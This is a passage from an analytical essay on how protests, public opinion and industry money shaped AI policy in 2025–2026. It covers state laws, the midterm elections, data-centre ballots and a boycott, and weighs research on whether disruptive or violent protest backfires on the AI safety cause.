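| A series of marches instead of no further plans | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

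A march with all four advantages got an average of 6.4 for agreement, and a march with none got 5.3. The politicians' existing views mattered far more. Wouters and Walgrave estimated that the politician most favourable to asylum seekers would score 8.6 and the least favourable 2.4, a difference more than five times as large as the one between the marches.

Every politician saw a march, so the experiment can't show whether a small, messy protest is better than no protest. The politicians also answered within minutes and reported only what they intended to do. The two versions each politician saw were opposites, which may have made the differences more obvious than they would be on the evening news.

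Wouters and Walgrave expect protests to influence politicians more on newer issues than on asylum, the subject of their experiment, because politicians already have firm views on asylum. That could help AI protesters, since many politicians have only recently had to take a position on AI. But no march about extinction risk in 2026 clearly drew more than 500 people, the size of the small march in the experiment. Organisers would find it easier to improve their message than to gather ten times as many people.

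### Who was behind the state laws?

California and New York both passed laws in 2025 to reduce catastrophic risks from the most capable models. State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, and State Assembly member Alex Bores was the architect of New York's RAISE Act. Both laws passed before any march about extinction risk had drawn hundreds of people.

Experts had a clearer role than protesters in California's AI legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of academics how the state should regulate AI. Wiener then drew on their report for SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025. Reichstadter had started his hunger strike outside its office a week earlier, but he wanted Anthropic to stop developing dangerous AI, which the bill did not require.

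SB 53 makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's law has similar aims. According to Investor.bg's *Докато се бори с конкуренцията от OpenAI, Anthropic се изправя и срещу*, Anthropic argued that without such rules, competition would tempt labs to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes. Such laws can stop labs from becoming less careful, but labs can obey them and still train their next model on schedule.

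A lab's support for regulation may also have little to do with the public. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Anthropic had worried about AI risk since its founding, so it could have supported SB 53 even if no voter had heard of the bill. OpenAI, facing the same public opinion, lobbied for fewer safeguards.

### Washington's voluntary accord

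The federal government went no further than a voluntary agreement. As of June 2026, President Trump had still not issued an executive order that could require companies to show new models to regulators before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump complained of "negative forces" raising dangers "that won't happen".

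Sixteen days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce the accord.

Public worry may have made Trump more willing to sign an accord, with elections five weeks away. But Americans had been worried about AI for years, whereas the labs' leaders had only just united behind a call for slower development. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outsiders examine their safety work. The accord therefore looks more like a response to the companies than to voters.

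Some Democrats proposed tougher measures, but mostly to address problems other than extinction risk. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders suggested giving a public fund half the shares in large AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested a tax on data centres. Axios linked the party's interest in AI to growing discontent among voters. Sanders's fund could give the government some influence over the labs, but neither proposal would by itself require anyone to test a model.

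### Did AI decide the November elections?

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped shape important races. Politicians of both parties had come to see the issue as dangerous. By August, candidates had spent more than $35 million on adverts against data centres, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Nearly 8% of video adverts mentioned data centres, up from 1% a year earlier.

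In a private memo that month, Republican strategists called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Jon Husted, a senator from Ohio, had been the state's lieutenant governor for part of the period when it gave data centres $2.5 billion in tax breaks. He lost to Sherrod Brown, who had made opposition to data centres central to his campaign. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, introduced stricter rules for data centres during a close race (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Tech CEOs raved about AI at the G20*). He also lost, to Gina Hinojosa, another critic of data centres.

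Abbott's new rules show that public anger can change what a politician does before anyone votes. His defeat is weaker evidence, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The Straits Times' *US midterms* also cites the cost of living and the war in Iran as factors. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was a referendum on Trump and that voters who thought the economy was bad favoured Democrats. Brown and Hinojosa might have won without mentioning data centres.

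In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This figure isn't directly comparable with June's, when 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, because a voter can call many issues major but can choose only two as the most important. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56% would include people whose only complaint was noise from a nearby data centre.

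Extinction did come up in at least one victory speech. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI could wipe out humanity. He was using the risk of extinction to attack the very rich. Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House of Representatives, said Democrats had to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Legislators who see AI this way may support a pause, but higher taxes and protection for workers could also satisfy them.

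### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes the two main networks. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic, supports stricter regulation. Leading the Future wants lighter federal rules, and its backers include investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman.

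| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who had won when NDTV Profit reported | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its help. Its riskier choices did badly. AI groups spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost a seat her party had expected to keep.

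In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning and in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money. Their side lost nine of these races, on which it had spent $74.7 million. But according to The Straits Times, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million just on trying to defeat Brown in Ohio. Most of the money spent on the lost races therefore probably came from that industry, and its failure is weak evidence of how voters see AI.

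AI was more clearly at issue when Bores ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York that June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. Other legislators could take his loss as a warning not to regulate AI, although Public First had spent $15 million to support him. Wiener, who wrote California's law, won his race for Congress with Public First's help.

Many OpenAI employees objected to the attack on Bores, and Brockman, one of the company's leaders, dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, the same amount he had given it earlier in the year. The employees influenced his political spending, but NDTV Profit does not report that OpenAI changed its plans for AI.

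Money did not always secure loyalty either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on adverts supporting Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. But the industry can block a federal law without the support of most politicians. A bill normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so its opponents only have to stop it at one of these stages.

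### Towns that voted against data centres

On the day of the midterms, voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, according to figures from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The results included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Other towns wanted more control over large projects. Grove City, Ohio, voted on whether to require approval for any development that used more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

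These votes followed a wave of protest, including 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 states in July 2026. The demonstrations may have encouraged people to vote for restrictions, or the same local anger may have produced both. Either way, the campaigners could get what they wanted from their own town, an advantage that people who protest about extinction don't have.

Fewer data centres could also slow AI development, even if the voters were thinking only of their electricity bills. Opposition has already disrupted a large data centre in New Mexico meant for OpenAI. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, reports that environmental groups and regulators made it hard to secure power for the site. Oracle, which is developing it, invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company when events outside its control stop it from delivering.

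But developers may build elsewhere, as the German drug companies did. The delay would raise a lab's costs. If the lab ran short of computing power, it could charge customers more or serve fewer of them instead of training smaller models. Local restrictions also don't regulate how carefully a lab must test a model, so they could slow the labs a little without making them safer.

### The QuitGPT boycott

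Customers can put pressure on a lab by leaving. In early March 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT because OpenAI had accepted a military contract. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon about safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons had broken down, and OpenAI had replaced Anthropic as the military's main AI supplier.

Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a protest of about three dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Posts about quitting ChatGPT had received tens of thousands of upvotes on Reddit, but upvotes don't show that anyone cancelled, and Platformer gives no number of cancelled subscriptions.

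A boycott would have to be very large to hurt OpenAI financially. By the end of February, the company had annualized revenue of $25 billion. More than a million people paying $20 a month for a basic subscription would have to cancel to reduce that by 1%.

Many of the protesters had switched to another AI company or already preferred one. One woman had moved to Google's Gemini, although Google also had a contract with the Pentagon. Several used Anthropic's Claude, which the military was already using in its operations in Iran. Customers who switch can punish one lab, but their money goes to a competitor developing the same technology.

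OpenAI did respond to the wider criticism. After its first attempt to reassure the public failed, it was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon again to add safeguards. Three dozen protesters are unlikely to have caused this alone, since the dispute was national news and some OpenAI staff had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. In a leaked memo, Amodei claimed that OpenAI had accepted the original safeguards mainly to placate its employees. He was criticising a competitor and later apologised for the memo's tone, but employees are a plausible source of pressure.

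The protesters' concerns ranged from surveillance to water use, and several were handing out a petition to tax billionaires. David Krueger, who had helped shape the 2023 extinction statement, warned the crowd that AI would "kill everybody". He told Platformer he wanted to form a broad coalition against AI. In the Belgian experiment, however, politicians were less willing to act when marchers had several messages, even though hardly anyone would have objected to the second one, peace in Syria. OpenAI could also change its military contract, and so meet the demand most of the crowd shared, without doing anything about extinction.

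### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares to the public has to tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its prospectus shortly before the November elections, and 93 of its 335 pages covered risks. The company warned that a serious safety incident at any leading lab could cause "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that would harm its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

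Anthropic was more specific about data centres, writing that their opponents had become better organised and were coordinating across areas, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. The company feared that its prominence could draw attention to projects associated with it. It also warned that some investors might stay away if they thought its environmental and social policies were inadequate.

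Companies write these passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list remote dangers as well as likely ones. The mention of a backlash therefore doesn't show that it worried Anthropic's managers much. Their actions are better evidence. Anthropic said it was adding data centres abroad to reduce its dependence on the United States, which suggests that it took local opposition seriously, but it responded by building elsewhere rather than building less.

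Investors may also want a lab to move faster. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to develop better AI. He also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow development on its own. An investor who accepts the company's argument about its rivals might worry about a public backlash and still vote against any manager who proposed a pause.

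After the election, some large investors reportedly doubted whether Anthropic could reach the $1.5 trillion valuation it hoped for. Financial Express links their doubts to a fall in AI share prices, but that doesn't show how much voters influenced the investors. Anthropic still went public on 19 November in a record share sale, so the backlash had not stopped it from raising money.

### How executives explain their unpopularity

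Many AI executives describe the public's hostility as a problem of trust. In August 2026, Amodei said the industry faced a crisis of trust and would need a breakthrough such as curing cancer to win people back, Quiroz-Gutierrez writes. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta blamed some of his competitors' language, writing in a 6,500-word essay on the benefits of AI that it was "surprising" that so many developers' talk was "so filled with doom". Wilkins (2026) argues in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI* that such executives are trying to use better messages to solve a problem their products caused.

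If Zuckerberg is right that gloomy talk makes AI unpopular, labs have a reason to say less about danger. By September, Amodei and Altman had both softened their warnings about jobs. Amodei, who once said AI could replace half of white-collar jobs, now said it would multiply jobs, and Altman thought a "jobs apocalypse" unlikely. They may have changed their minds because of new evidence. But if they were responding to public anger, that anger made their statements more reassuring and did not necessarily make jobs safer.

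Unpopularity can also lead executives to support regulation, because they hope people will trust a company more if someone else checks its work. This could explain Anthropic's funding of Public First, but so could the company's long-standing concern about safety. Brockman and Andreessen faced the same hostile public and funded the other side. Executives' reactions therefore seem to depend heavily on what they already wanted.

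The hardest examples to find are of a lab adopting new safety measures because of its own unpopularity. OpenAI's attempt to add safeguards to its military contract is the best candidate. Anthropic also agreed to let in outside evaluators, but Amodei did not give public opinion as the reason.

The companies have done more about electricity bills, which voters can see for themselves. In March, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged at the White House to pay for the new power generation their data centres need. The pledge carries no penalties, so states and local power companies would have to enforce it through the rates they agree. If it works, people living near data centres will have one less reason to object to them, and the labs will have more electricity for training.

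## When do protests set the public or the labs against the cause?

Some people who fear extinction from AI think protests do their cause more harm than good. They worry that the public may lose sympathy, and that support may split along party lines, so that one party blocks any law. They also worry that lab staff who feel attacked may stop listening, and that officials and companies may associate moderate advisers with the protesters and cut off their access.

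### Leicht's case against a mass movement

In September 2025, Leicht argued that a popular AI safety movement would probably do more harm than good. He wrote that most people who want AI regulated are not thinking about loss of control. A large movement would have to recruit people worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, and unite them with very simple claims. Those other concerns could then dominate the movement, because they lead to clearer demands and suit populist politicians better.

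Leicht thinks this movement would find it unusually hard to keep its demands in line with its goal, because nobody can see extinction risk fall. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move on from seat belts to speed limits and show their members why. Without such a measure, members tend to treat any change of demand as a betrayal. His example is a demand to limit models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, which he considered unworkable by 2025.

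Leicht also fears that organising would make politicians take existing support for AI regulation less seriously. That year, 99 senators voted down a proposal to stop American states from passing AI laws. He credits public opposition, which the senators heard about through Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and believed was spontaneous. A politician who hears from 5,000 opponents of AI cares less about their votes than about the many other voters who may feel the same. If AI safety donors turn out to have organised the 5,000, the politician learns much less from their letters about what other voters think. PauseAI did campaign against the proposal, but Leicht says its role was too small compared with Bannon's to discredit the rest of the opposition.

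Finally, Leicht expects opponents to blame moderate organisations for whatever protesters do. Few people know the field well enough to tell the groups apart, and the same donors may fund both kinds. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, is PauseAI's largest single funder. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow concerns, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

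Part of his forecast came true in 2026, when public anger about AI was mostly about data centres, jobs and military contracts. But people who oppose a data centre next door don't need AI safety campaigners to organise them. Much of this anger would probably have grown anyway, and politicians could then have responded to it without hearing about extinction.

*Don't associate AI safety with activism*, a short LessWrong essay, makes the simpler objection that people increasingly distrust activists. The writer accepts that PauseAI's members are thoughtful and don't vandalise art or block roads, but says they use the language and style of groups that do, and expects this to repel more people than it attracts. A PauseAI member replied that people usually saw the group as naive, not sinister. The writer then admitted to relying only on a general impression.

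### Who loses support when protesters break the rules?

Experiments give better evidence of how people react to activists. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six, with 3,399 participants in total by Psyciencia's count. Participants read about protests, some mild and some extreme, for causes such as animal rights, banning abortion and opposing Donald Trump. Extreme protests were those that people saw as harmful or highly disruptive, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Participants supported a movement less when its protests were extreme, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less.

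Even sympathisers reacted this way. *The Activist's Dilemma*, a paper from Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who held up cars heading to a campaign event. Participants apparently judged these actions immoral and then identified less with the protesters.

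Extreme protests that attract attention and put pressure on institutions can also reduce public support. Many activists seem unaware of this. In a survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, which they expected to win public support.

Extreme groups might still help moderate ones. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this radical flank effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, others that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held ordinary demonstrations. The table shows average support, with higher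 numbers meaning more support.

| | First group peaceful | First group extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the second group | 5.01 | 5.25 |

The first group lost about four times as much support as the second gained. In the other experiment, which used climate groups, the moderates gained a similar amount, about 0.14 standard deviations, which is a small effect.

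Simpson and colleagues also varied what the first group wanted, from better conditions on farms to an end to all use of animals. The more extreme demand did not clearly raise support for the second group in either experiment. Only extreme tactics did, and PauseAI's protests are lawful, so this counts against Elmore's hope that calling for a pause would make inside campaigners look reasonable. Stop AI's blockades are closer to those tactics, though far milder than what the invented group did.

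*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, to oppose new oil and gas projects. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. In its earlier account of the study, Social Change Lab reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

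This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment because it wasn't random who heard about the blockade. People who followed the news closely that week might have heard more about both groups. Support for climate policies rose, but no more among people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil, so the rise was probably due to the United Nations climate summit under way at the time.

Other researchers disagree about whether radical groups help moderate ones. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a French experiment with 8,001 people, in which different participants read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, and a moderate group gained nothing. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with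 1,407 Austrians in which a radical group helped a moderate one, but only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions.

### Why the activists can lose while the cause doesn't

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured support for different things. A driver stuck behind a blockade may come to dislike the protesters but still think about climate change for the first time in months and give ten pounds to a moderate charity that never blocks roads.

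Jarren Nylund and colleagues ran two studies of disruptive climate protests, one with 178 Australian students and the other with 511 people in Britain (Anthropocene Magazine, *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025). They found that the protests put people off the activists, but found no evidence that the protests reduced support for climate action. Joly likewise found that people disliked obstruction without clearly turning against the protesters' goals.

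Disruptive protests may reduce support for their specific demand more than for the general cause. Clara Vandeweerdt told the University of Copenhagen (2025) that people in her research ranked climate change as more important after seeing coverage of disruptive protests. But those who saw activists block a road to oppose new motorways became more likely to support the motorways. If AI protests work the same way, a blockade might lead people to see AI as a more important issue while turning them against a ban on AGI.

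The French researchers and Feinberg's team also found damage to the cause, so the studies do disagree. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, suggest this is partly because experiments usually record a first reaction to an unfamiliar group, whereas surveys about real campaigns include people who have seen many protests and may have got used to them. Most people have probably never seen an AI blockade, so the experiments may be the better guide for now.

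Disruption does attract attention. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, compared British newspaper coverage of several climate groups. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a London march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, yet Just Stop Oil's small disruptive actions got more coverage that month. Much of Just Stop Oil's coverage was about disorder and crime, and over two years 1,353 articles mentioning the group used the term "eco-zealots". Berglund and colleagues still concluded that the group had not turned the public against cutting emissions, and that it had pushed politicians to discuss new oil and gas licences.

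### Do protests divide the parties?

Average support for a cause can stay the same while the parties become more divided over it. Suppose support for a pause starts at 50% in two parties of equal size, then rises to 70% in one and falls to 30% in the other. A national poll would still show 50%, but a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate would be much harder to pass.

Mayrhofer and colleagues found a split like this in Germany. They used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments about two climate groups, the moderate Fridays for Future and the road-blocking Last Generation. In months when Last Generation got more coverage, comments on left-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future, and comments on right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The pattern didn't last over longer periods, and people who comment on news articles may hold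 stronger views than other readers.

The British data point the same way, though less clearly. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who felt little connection with Friends of the Earth tended to become less supportive of climate policies, while those who identified with that group tended to become more supportive. Both shifts were small enough to be due to chance.

A partisan gap has opened over AI too, as American liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023 while conservatives are about as worried as before. There is no evidence that protests caused this gap. The marches were small, and Trump's dismissal of the danger reached far more people. A backlash against protesters would also probably have made conservatives less worried, which hasn't happened.

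Protesters could still widen the gap by joining other campaigns. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical woman who warns that an asteroid will hit the Earth but also shares her opinions about zoning. Her listeners start to question whether the asteroid is real, and treat it as one more political cause. The essay is about what AI safety figures post online, but its argument applies equally to a rally that combines extinction with water use and billionaires. A broad coalition draws bigger crowds but may lose the conservative support that helped defeat the 2025 proposal against state laws.

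### The threat to OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI's members then blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested some of them. In November 2025, a member of their defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national headlines. The next month, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

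By then Stop AI had removed Kirchner, one of its co-founders. He had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the company told employees to shelter in place. Stop AI had itself warned OpenAI and the police. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. The evidence that he made the threat is the callers' account.

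On 10 April 2026, someone attempted to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened. According to Transformer, he had written online about the risk of extinction, and officers reportedly found a document with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days, police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued.

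Moreno-Gama's known links to the protest groups are slight. He posted 34 messages over two years in PauseAI's public chat forum on Discord. In one, from December 2025, he wrote "it's time to actually act", but PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting when told that it would.

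Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. They have an interest in playing down the connection, and someone can absorb a group's ideas without joining it. But neither Goldman nor Transformer reports that anyone in either group encouraged him.

Wasow's findings on the 1960s suggest that violence like this could turn the public against the cause. The Annenberg survey partly tests this for AI, because the same Americans answered it shortly before the attack and again two to three months after. Their answers showed no sign that they had turned against regulation. The survey didn't measure opinions of protesters, so respondents may have lost sympathy for them without changing their minds about AI. The claim that violence harms AI protest is still an inference from other movements.

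People in the AI safety field condemned the attack, but Transformer quotes social media users who joked about it or asked how to pay the suspects' bail. These comments can't show how common such views were, but they suggest that some of the public's anger at AI companies has little to do with the groups that protest about extinction.

### Have the labs and moderate advisers pulled away?

Lab staff had reason to be frightened after these events, and a frightened employee may see the next protester as a possible attacker. Such an employee may also hesitate to publicly support a slowdown if colleagues associate the idea with violence.

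More than 1,100 lab employees still signed "Pacing the Frontier" less than four months after the attack. Hundreds of them worked at OpenAI, which both incidents had targeted, and a larger share of staff signed there than at Google DeepMind. More people might have signed in a calmer year. But the fear that attitudes among lab staff have hardened still lacks good evidence, and most of the public evidence from 2026 suggests that staff have become more open to slowing down.

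The Center for AI Safety provides one clear example of a moderate organisation protecting its reputation. It parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. As far as is known, the Center has kept all its access to officials and companies.

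The labs did not shut outsiders out either. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. So lost access is also still mainly a fear, though technical evaluators may be safe from association with protesters while campaigners who meet politicians are not.

Backlash would be more likely if people couldn't tell moderate and radical groups apart. In the Austrian experiment, moderates gained only by distancing themselves from radicals, and Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents could reverse the effect by convincing the public that the two are one group. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and Stop AI took part in the March 2026 march in San Francisco, where Elmore and Soares spoke. A passer-by would have seen one crowd, even though PauseAI can point to its rules and to the founders it expelled.

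### Would silence be safer?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long followed both groups, thinks banning violence isn't enough. She told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may see attacking it as self-defence.

But the same belief can come from a book, a podcast or a lab leader's own warning, and these would remain if the marches ended. Transformer points out that climate activists have described an existential threat for decades without a matching rise in violence against oil executives. That comparison is reassuring about the movement as a whole, but it can't rule out violence by a few individuals.

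Lawful protest may also give angry people an alternative to violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks ignoring people's concerns about AI can feed resentment. He cited the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who turned to breaking machines after nobody addressed their complaints. He also thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

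Nobody has shown that AI protests prevent violence. Moreno-Gama had found two nonviolent groups and allegedly attacked anyway. But Stop AI's rules led the group to expel Kirchner and led its members to raise the alarm about him. Someone outside a group who made the same threat might have had no colleagues to report it.

Silence would also leave the debate to others. McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the law. If the AI safety community stays out of politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out". Leicht's narrow groups could partly solve this by pressing for particular laws without protests about extinction. But a group that campaigns only about copyright or child safety has little reason to ask for a pause.
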